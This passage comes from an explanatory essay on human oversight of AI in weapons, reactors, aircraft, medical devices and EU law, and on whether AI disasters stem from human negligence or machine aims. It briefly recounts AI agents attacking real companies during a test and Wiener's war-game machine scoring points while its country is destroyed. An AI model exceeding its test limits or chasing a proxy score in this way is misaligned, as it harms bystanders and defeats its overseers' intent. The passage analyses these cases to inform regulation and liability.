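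States agreed on these words partly because they interpreted them differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a binding protocol.

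The conference to decide the next step opened in Geneva on 16 November. WGCU reports that at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts may develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, but Stop Killer Robots, a coalition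 of campaign groups, called it "watered-down".

Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have to produce an instrument, which earlier mandates did not require, but any country that opposes binding rules can still block them in 2028. At the UN General Assembly in October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

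### The case for meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want the rules to require "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a detailed philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
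- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use has to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

A drone that attacks ammunition trucks would meet the tracking condition only if it did not attack when the driver surrendered or children climbed aboard. It would meet the tracing condition only if someone, perhaps the commander, understood how it might go wrong and accepted responsibility for sending it.

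Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and approval does not guarantee that either condition is met. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch, but the system's warning did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly. The account's main strength is that it explains why human approval is not enough. Its main weakness is that the tracking condition is hard to test. An inspector would need a list of every fact that should change the drone's behaviour, and nobody can write that list in full.

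The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prefers limits that are easier to check. During the Geneva conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house where soldiers are sleeping would not qualify, because it is a military target only while they use it. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control.

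The ban on targeting people is the strongest part of these proposals. Whether a person is a lawful target can depend on a gesture of surrender or a disabling wound, whereas a tank is easier to recognise and rarely has a civilian use. Some risk would remain under the ban because a program can mistake a tractor for a tank, and a tank's crew can also surrender. Supporters also fear that cheap weapons that target people will spread to armed groups and repressive police forces. A treaty couldn't fully prevent this, but it could make such weapons harder to buy.

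### The case for judgment before launch

Michael Horowitz, the co-author of the aircraft-recognition experiments, ran the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision. He and the US government defend "human judgment" as the better standard. Commanders have never controlled most weapons, such as artillery shells, torpedoes and homing missiles, all the way to impact. On this view, a commander acts responsibly by understanding the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to expect a lawful result.

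The US government argued in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that an operator might control every function of a weapon but approve its recommendations by reflex, and so exercise very little judgment. The experiments on automation bias support this. An operator with two seconds and a blurred picture may also make a worse decision than a commander who had an hour to study the area.

This argument works well for a short flight to a place the commander has examined, but it weakens as the weapon searches a larger area for longer. Suppose a program mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. A missile that searches 1 square kilometre for ten seconds might scan two civilian vehicles, which gives one wrong match per 500 launches on average. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre and new ones every hour, scans 1,200 and averages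 1.2 wrong matches per flight. The commander may have been equally careful before both launches, but could assess far less of what the drone would encounter.

The directive addresses this problem by limiting time and area, but it sets no maximum, so a commander could choose a limit of six hours or six days. The ICRC also supports limits on how long and where such weapons operate. The two sides are therefore closer on time and area than their slogans suggest, but they still disagree strongly about whether the limits should bind every country and whether a machine may ever select a person as its target.

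### Speed, jamming and ship defences

The need for a fast response is clearest when ships defend themselves against missiles. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last 2 kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds, too little time for a person to approve firing. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby.

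In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun mistakenly shot down a US aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. Still, the Phalanx has a much easier task than a drone over a town. Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at missile speed, the gun has a short range, and the crew can leave it off when no attack is likely. It also follows programmed rules. Its record supports automatic defence in such conditions, but provides little evidence about learning programs that search for people or vehicles on land.

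Jamming is a separate argument against requiring approval just before a drone strikes, because an enemy could then stop the attack by cutting the drone's radio link. An operator can often solve this by selecting a tank while the link still works and letting the drone steer itself for the last kilometre. Under the directive, that drone is semi-autonomous, and a person has still chosen the target. This solution fails if the jamming begins before the drone's camera can show the tank. The commander must then give up the attack, use a weapon aimed at fixed coordinates, or let the drone choose the target.

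Giving up an attack is often tolerable, because the target may still be there tomorrow. It is less tolerable if an enemy's drones fire without waiting for a person. This is the strongest argument for the Pentagon's view that adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems, but there is little public evidence for judging it. WGCU reports that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, and A News notes that public information does not always show how much a human contributed to a particular attack.

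### Nuclear launch

Major powers have publicly accepted something close to a strict human-in-the-loop rule only for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment with no inspections, and Russia was not part of it.

The US Congress adopted a related policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy, but unlike with the White House framework of 2024, a president can't repeal it alone.

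The need for speed is a weaker argument for automating nuclear launch than for automating a ship's defences. A ship that waits ten seconds may sink, but a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate hours after an attack. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

These commitments cover the decision to launch, but do not rule out AI in the warning systems that inform it. A president with ten minutes to decide would depend heavily on those systems. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning, but he had to reject it without knowing the cause.

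## What do the rules for reactors, aircraft and medical devices require?

Binding law determines who may operate a civil reactor's controls. In the US, section 50.54 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations requires a plant's owner to let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate them, with an exception mainly for supervised trainees. The regulations define "controls" as equipment that directly affects a reactor's power level or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies down.

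An operator who moves the control rods on a learning program's advice therefore needs a licence. But the rule restricts only people, and many reactors already have systems that can move the rods automatically. Section 50.54 also requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. This operator is on the loop, but doesn't have to approve every rod movement. The main barrier to letting a learning program move the rods is that the NRC would have to accept it as part of the plant's design.

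### Why protection must be separate from control

The NRC judges designs for conventional power reactors against the general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of its regulations. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* applies those criteria to a plant's instruments and control equipment. The criteria date from 1971, long before anyone proposed putting a neural network in a reactor, but they cover any kind of controller.

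Criterion 24 requires the protection system to remain complete after the failure of any part that it shares with the control system. Suppose a core has three temperature sensors, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when any two pass the limit. The coolant program also reads one of them. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the program reduces the flow and the core heats up. The protection system then needs both of its remaining sensors to work, but the criteria require it to survive one more failure. With a fourth sensor, two good ones would remain after that second failure. A plant may therefore share a sensor with the program only if the protection system can lose that sensor and one more and still work.

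Other criteria require the protection system to fail into a safe state and, where practical, to use different kinds of equipment, so that one fault can't disable all of it. Criterion 25 requires the system to protect the fuel against any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the chain reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. This is a limited form of assuming the worst command, because it covers only single malfunctions. A learning program that ran the rods, the coolant and the water supply to the steam generators could get all three wrong at once, and a safety analysis based on single malfunctions might not cover that combination.

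The NRC is less strict with small research reactors. It accepts in its guidance that most non-power facilities can pose an acceptably small risk even if the protection system is not separate from other subsystems. Research reactors are therefore a likely place for early trials of learning controllers, but a good record there would not show that a program could safely share equipment with a large power reactor's protection system.

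### Advanced reactors

The NRC has a separate set of rules, Part 53, for advanced reactors. As of July 2026, eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* distinguished plants that depend on operators to deal with an accident from plants designed to manage without them. In both kinds, only licensed people may manipulate the controls. A qualified person must also approve any decision to depart from the licence in an emergency.

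Part 53 allows more automation when a plant adjusts its output to grid demand. An operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits must be able to refuse a demand immediately if meeting it could threaten safety. A plant that uses either of the automated options doesn't need a person to judge each demand.

The section doesn't mention learning systems, so a developer could propose one for this job but would have to convince the NRC that the plant was safe with it. The most promising design would pair a learning program that proposes changes in output with a simple, separate system that blocks the dangerous ones.

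### The three regulators' joint paper

The joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US regulators contains the fullest public account of how they think about such proposals. According to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), this was the first time international regulators had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector. The principles aren't binding, and one country may reject a use of AI that another accepts.

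The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission classify uses of AI by how badly a failure could affect safety and how much the AI does without a person. A program that helps engineers design a safety system could cause serious harm, but the engineers have time to check its output before anyone builds the system. A program that runs a control or protection function could cause the same harm with no time for a check, so either it must work properly or more robust equipment must limit the damage when it doesn't.

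The regulators consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of safety, which leaves little hope for the first option at present. The remaining option is the robust equipment. Where no conventional equipment could prevent the consequences of a failure, they expect AI to be very hard to justify until better verification methods exist.

They also cite the engineering principle that a technology should be as simple as possible for its job. This favours a short rule over a neural network for an emergency shutdown, but is less helpful for tasks such as spotting a crack in a photograph of a weld.

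In the paper, the regulators are more open to learning systems where a failure would be tolerable. For example, nuclear workers handle some radioactive material through gloves fixed in the wall of a sealed box. A robot could do this work and spare them a radiation dose. The robot might damage the box, but the regulators suggest that this risk may be negligible compared with the benefit. They would still expect designers to plan how to recover from a failure.

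No standard specifically covered programs that advise control-room operators. The regulators would expect the plant to apply the existing standards for control rooms and software, list the gaps and find another way to manage each one. They also want plants to decide in advance how control passes from an AI system to a person, and when it may go back. Without a rule for handing control back, an operator who takes over a valve may return it ten minutes later to a program that still has the same fault.

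### Learning systems in reactors today

No learning system appears to directly control a power reactor's safety functions. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that the industry had limited experience with AI in safety and security applications, and that much of the activity was research. Nuclear companies have usually been slow to adopt new technology, and many have taken a long time even to replace analogue instruments with digital ones.

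Companies have announced much more modest uses. In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric announced a generative AI tool that helps staff at its Diablo Canyon plant in California search the plant's documents. Such a tool can't move a valve, but a wrong answer about a maintenance procedure could still matter if nobody checked the original document. The NRC has continued to hold workshops on AI. It planned to discuss regulatory and technical questions about nuclear uses at the sixth, which suggests that it had not yet settled them.

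### Europe's levels of AI in aircraft

Aviation regulators have gone further towards detailed rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, classifies an AI system by its authority, meaning its ability to make decisions without a person's approval. Its guidance of March 2024 has six levels:

- **1A:** the system collects, organises or predicts information for the pilot.
- **1B:** it suggests what to do, and the pilot decides.
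- **2A:** it can act automatically, but the pilot can check every decision and intervene in every action. For example, the pilot can abandon a landing that the system has decided to continue.
- **2B:** it makes some decisions fairly independently and shares tasks with the pilot, who can still intervene in every action.
- **3A:** it runs the operation, and a person can override certain decisions after an alert.
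- **3B:** it runs the operation with no human supervision.

Level 1B corresponds to a human in the loop, levels 2A to 3A to a human on the loop, and level 3B to a human out of the loop. EASA gives each system the highest level it can reach in any situation, and tells developers to assume the higher level if they are in doubt. A company therefore can't call its system an adviser if the system can do more than advise during any part of the flight.

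EASA also restricts the use of machine learning according to how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Level B covers failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people on board. EASA will initially accept no machine-learning component that contains level A or B parts, or level C parts if the component learned from unlabelled data. This excludes the tasks in which a learning program could most directly cause a crash.

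The guidance applies only to models that are frozen when EASA approves them. In *Navigating the Runway*, EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that its proposed rules would not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would retrain a program offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

### The state of Europe's proposals

EASA published its first set of proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to connect the general rules to those for each part of aviation.

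In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on level 3 and on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for the fusion controllers. The public could comment until 12 August. The draft considers operations with a person in a remote location or with nobody present at all, but it is still under discussion and does not approve any aircraft.

Developers don't always have to wait for the final rules. EASA already applies its earlier guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions, extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules did not anticipate.

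EASA (2026) warned Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested they ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. EASA also proposes to waive formal qualification for software tools that aviation companies use in safety work if someone fully and independently verifies the output. This is sensible as long as the verifier actually checks the output before approving it.

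### Learned and learning AI in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which is static in use, from "learning AI", which adapts while it operates. The designer directly controls the behaviour of learned AI. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the FAA as saying that learning AI may change in ways that weaken its original safety. The agency therefore wants different assurance methods for each.

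Suppose an airline has 200 aircraft running the same learned program, so one set of tests covers them all. If each copy kept learning from its own flights, the airline would soon have 200 different programs, and testing one would provide little evidence about the other 199.

The FAA also objects to treating AI as a colleague. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot, because a pilot who thinks of a program as a person may expect it to fail the way a person would. It also holds that when automation takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility for that task moves to the system's designer and never to the AI.

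The FAA plans to introduce AI gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm, and to keep its existing safety requirements where they are adequate. For large airliners, these include the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. According to the roadmap, the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance already use risk models developed through machine learning in place of scenarios written by engineers. The resulting logic is fixed before the aircraft flies.

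### The missing industry standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the detailed steps of checking software. Europe and the United States have been working on a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee writing it has existed since 2019. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

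EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its 2025 annual report, published in June 2026, so the date may have slipped. The committee also plans a separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, for which EUROCAE set a target of June 2027. A developer who trains a flight controller by trial and error will probably wait longer for an agreed method than one who trains a camera program on labelled pictures.

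Until the standard is ready, each applicant has to work out a method with the regulator. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, found that engineers were still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes to a learning device before making them. Congress confirmed this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and their combined benefits and risks.

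Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in X-rays, and its manufacturer expects hospitals to buy a new kind of scanner. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain the program on images from that scanner and release the new version if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate is at least 90 per cent. If the new version detects 376 out of 400 collapsed lungs, or 94 per cent, the lower end is 91.7 per cent and the manufacturer can release it. If it detects 94 out of 100, the smaller sample puts the lower end at 89.3 per cent, so the update fails. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as using the program to find tumours, would normally need a new application.

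A manufacturer can undermine such a test by repeating it. If each inadequate version has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the manufacturer tries ten such versions on independent sets of images, the chance that at least one passes is 22 per cent (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If the manufacturer reuses the same images instead, developers may gradually fit the program to them. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts and protects the test images.

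Such a plan can also include updates that a device makes automatically. The FDA therefore does not always require a frozen model, but the manufacturer must specify the permitted changes in advance. The three nuclear regulators mention a similar process of predetermined change control for plants. A reactor operator would find it harder to use because a plant has almost no records of real accidents on which to test a new version, while hospitals produce thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses.

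The FDA also allows some learning devices to reach a conclusion without a doctor. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. A clinic can use its result without a specialist interpreting the image. In the trial the FDA cited, the program correctly identified 87 per cent of patients with more than mild damage and 90 per cent of the other patients.

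IDx-DR decides whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist, so it does not control equipment that could injure someone within seconds. A patient whose disease it misses can still lose their sight, but there is usually time for another examination. The Therac-25 accidents showed that hardware must block a radiation overdose whatever the software does, and the same would apply to a learning program that controlled a radiation beam.

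### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisors must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

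A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties match most of the conditions for effective supervision. The act does not set a minimum time for the supervisor to respond, but a provider would struggle to call oversight effective if the harm occurred before the supervisor could act. The requirement for a safe state also matters, because switching off the coolant program does not help if the valve stays closed.

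Article 14 generally allows a system to act without a human in the loop if someone can watch and stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police database. With some exemptions for the authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The EU requires more approval before a police officer acts on a face match than before a program adjusts a power station's equipment. One reason may be that two people can compare photographs in a minute, while some power equipment has to respond at once.

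The act also allows systems to keep learning after deployment, but their providers must guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs distort what it learns next. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment, as with the FDA's plans.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Aircraft are handled through aviation law, and EASA says its proposed rules are meant to add the act's requirements for high-risk AI to that law.

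The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore does not apply when a European army buys a drone that selects its own targets, although the law of war still does. If the manufacturer also sells the drone's recognition program to a civilian police force, the exclusion does not cover that use.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | May the model act alone? | Must it be frozen? | Independent backup | Who signs |
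|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors | No general ban, but no known approval for safety functions | No specific rule, but changes could invalidate the safety case | Protection system that survives the failure of any part shared with control | The owner applies, the NRC licenses the plant, and licensed operators run it |
| European aircraft (EASA) | Under supervision at level 2; level 3 guidance is a draft | Yes | Depends on the harm; no single failure may cause a catastrophe in a large airliner | The developer shows compliance and EASA certifies |
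| US aircraft (FAA) | No general ban; lower-risk uses come first | Not in every case, but learning AI needs separate methods | Same rule for large airliners | The designer is responsible and the FAA approves |
| US medical devices (FDA) | Yes, for some approved uses | No, if an approved plan covers the changes | Depends on the device's hazards | The manufacturer applies and the FDA authorises |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Yes, if people can oversee and stop it | No, but providers must control the risks of continued learning | No general rule; a means of stopping safely | The provider declares compliance, sometimes after an outside assessment |

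None of these sectors requires a person to approve every action. Reactors and airliners have the strictest rules on backup, while medical devices have the clearest process for updating a model.

### Whether the rules keep out safer technology

Critics argue that cautious rules lead to deaths when a learning system would be safer than the equipment or people it could replace. Regulators partly agree. EASA accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't, and the FAA admits that uncertainty over acceptable methods keeps products off the market. The delays may be long. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve level 3B systems until 2050, though this is a forecast and not a legal deadline.

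EASA replies that its limits let low-risk uses advance faster and give developers clear boundaries. It also holds that AI must not lower the level of safety the public already expects. The strength of that reply depends on how safe the existing system is.

Suppose a flight-control function causes one accident in 10 million flights. A learning program has a 90 per cent chance of halving that rate and a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden fault that raises it to ten accidents in 10 million flights. The expected rate with the program is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 accidents per 10 million flights. Adopting it now would therefore raise the expected rate by 45 per cent, even though the program is probably safer. It becomes the better choice only when further evidence brings the chance of a hidden fault below about 5 per cent.

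Suppose a clinic misses 30 of every 100 cases of eye disease. A new program would probably miss 13, but has a 10 per cent chance of missing 60. The expected number of missed cases is 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 60 = 17.7, so the clinic should use the program despite the same doubt. The critics therefore have a strong case in medicine, or where a robot could spare nuclear workers a dose of radiation, but a much weaker one in reactor protection, where simple equipment already works well.

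Starting with low-risk uses only partly solves the problem, because ten years of advising pilots gives little evidence of how a program would fly an aircraft. At some point a regulator has to let the program control something, with a backup that works without it.

Some pilots think regulators already allow too much. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This position would rule out EASA's level 2B and much of level 2A. It is hard to defend for emergencies that leave no time for a human decision, such as when a fighter jet is diving towards the ground with its pilot unconscious. It makes more sense for an airliner in ordinary flight, where two trained people are on board and have time to judge a program's advice.

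The lack of an agreed test method is the easiest problem to reduce. If engineers knew what evidence a regulator would accept, they could start collecting it earlier, without the regulator having to trust an unproven program any sooner.

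## Would a disaster come from human negligence or from the machine's own aims?

In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about whether learning machines were dangerous in themselves. Wiener was a mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Samuel was an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play checkers.

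Wiener (1960) pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them. He accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but feared they would do so too late to step in. He compared them to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. Likewise, a stop switch doesn't help an operator who doesn't know when to press it.

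Wiener thought learning machines would probably one day control the launch button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

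Samuel replied in September that a machine "does not possess a will". In his view, any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He never changed his mind. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also noted that Wiener had once held much the same view. In an earlier paper, Wiener had traced the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not to any independent will.

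Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than they seemed to, because Wiener's war machine doesn't need a will of its own to cause a disaster. It collects points because people trained it to, and Samuel could fairly call the result a human error in the scoring. They disagreed mainly about control. Samuel assumed that a machine does only what its programmer's rules specify, but this assumption fails for a neural network because no programmer writes its parameters.

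### When the law requires a precaution

Samuel's view that the failings are human has a legal counterpart in negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would take against a foreseeable harm. LibreTexts' *Negligence* lists four elements that someone suing for negligence must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. Suppose a company tests a learning program on a coolant rig whose network is also connected to a working plant. A wrong command reaches the plant and closes a valve, injuring several workers.

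- **Duty:** The company owed the workers reasonable care. AI developers already owe this to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, as the legal publication Lawfare explains.
- **Breach:** The company left the networks connected when a reasonable company would have separated them.
- **Causation:** The injuries would not have happened without the connection, and they were a foreseeable kind of result.
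- **Damages:** The workers suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Causation can be the hardest element to prove. Even if Uber's one-second braking delay was careless, for example, braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only slightly, so a court might not find that the delay caused the death. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, complains that legal scholars who write about AI have largely avoided causation.

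The best-known test for breach of duty comes from a case about an absent supervisor. On 4 January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York Harbor. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before. Nobody was on board to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

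Hand compared three quantities: the probability *P* of the accident, the size *L* of the loss and the burden *B* of the precaution. The owner is negligent to leave out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose it costs $200,000 to isolate the test rig, and without isolation there is a one-in-a-thousand chance over the rig's life of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million, five times the cost of isolation, so the company has a duty to isolate the rig. It would have the same duty at any probability above one in 5,000.

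The cost of a precaution should be compared with the expected loss it would prevent. If isolation stops nine out of ten such accidents, it saves an expected $900,000 and is still worth buying. A one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 billion accident would remain, which is an expected loss of $100,000, so the company would not be negligent for omitting a second barrier that cost $200,000. Courts seldom have such exact figures, and US judges usually tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would do rather than give them an equation.

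Nobody knows *P* for an experimental program. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need records from 15,000 similar rigs, each run for its whole life without an accident, to show that the chance was below one in 5,000. No company has such records. The company can argue from the rig's design instead, but it can't treat its ignorance of the program as evidence that the risk is small.

A company cannot defend itself simply by showing that its competitors take no more care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 decision in which Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable because their tugs had no working radios and missed storm warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

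### Negligence, recklessness and blameless error

Under the *Model Penal Code*, on which many US states have based their criminal law, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, while a negligent person should have noticed the risk but didn't. A manager who reads that a program sometimes closes the coolant valve by mistake and connects it anyway is reckless, and one who connects it without asking for the test results is negligent.

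A manager might also make a blameless error by commissioning thorough tests, isolating the rig and installing an independent protection system, but still having an accident from a fault that nobody could reasonably have found. Taking a risk is not negligent in itself. The newsletter fathomai contrasts driving at night, which is risky but not necessarily careless, with speeding through a residential area at night, which is careless.

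Criminal liability also requires worse conduct than civil liability does. Under the *Model Penal Code*, even criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, and many jurisdictions have a similar rule, according to Open Casebook. A company can therefore owe compensation for a death without having committed a crime.

An earlier incident can change how the same conduct is classified. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that it could not have expected its agents to attack real companies during a test. A developer that runs a similar test today without checking that its agents are isolated knows about the risk, so its conduct is closer to recklessness.

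### The case for blaming people

The negligence thesis holds that a disaster would come from human carelessness rather than from the machine's own aims. One point in its favour is that a machine can cause harm without intending to, as when a faulty counter in the Therac-25's software contributed to a fatal overdose. Chin and colleagues make a related argument that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. They describe four routes: people become unable to set or change their goals, the control loop fails, the system lacks the capacity to deal with disturbances, or its parts work towards conflicting goals. Only the last involves misaligned goals.

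Someone also has to give the program access to the equipment. An engineer connects it, a manager approves the test and, in a reactor, a regulator accepts the design. Any of them could refuse. In the Therac-25, Patriot, Uber and AI agent cases, people's decisions left out known precautions. The thesis is also useful because duties and penalties can influence people, but not a coolant program.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because investigators search for a missing precaution after every accident and nearly always find one. Suppose a plant could adopt 1,000 precautions and adopts the 950 that pass Hand's test. If one of the other 50 would have prevented a later accident, it will look like an obvious omission. To show negligence, an investigator has to establish that the precaution was worth its cost given what people knew before the accident.

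The choice between negligence and the machine's aims also leaves out malice. Lior divides AI risks into alignment failures, in which the AI's goals differ from those people gave it, capability failures, in which it malfunctions, and misuse. An officer who deliberately sends a drone to attack civilians is not negligent, and the drone is doing what the officer wants.

### Accidents without a clear culprit

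The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to produce accidents, whoever runs them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. As a result, several small faults can combine into a disaster.

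His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and valves that had been left closed blocked the backup supply. As pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Another instrument suggested that the system contained too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

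Combinations of faults are hard to foresee because there are so many. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of faults and about 166 million sets of three. Engineers can rule out most of these as harmless, but they can't study each one. A learning program adds to the problem because its response to an unusual combination of readings may be impossible to predict, and it may respond within milliseconds.

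Three Mile Island is a weaker example of an unavoidable accident than Perrow suggested, because an earlier incident suggests that negligence explains much of it. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer warned colleagues in 1978 that operators needed better instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in 2001 that management failures like this explain the accident better than complexity does.

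Perrow's argument still matters for a future accident that has no clear precursor. Negligence can explain such an accident only if we blame whoever decided to build such a complex system. That may be fair if a simpler system would have done the job. It is harder to justify if engineers followed the best practice of their time and a regulator approved the design, since the law would normally treat the accident as blameless.

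Perrow's account is also a reason to limit the number of safeguards, because each new device brings new interactions. The valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Perrow recommended reducing complexity and coupling where possible, and he thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. For a learning program in a plant, a more modest application of his account would be to let it control one valve, and adjust it only slowly, before anyone considers giving it the whole cooling system.

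### Blame that lands on the operator

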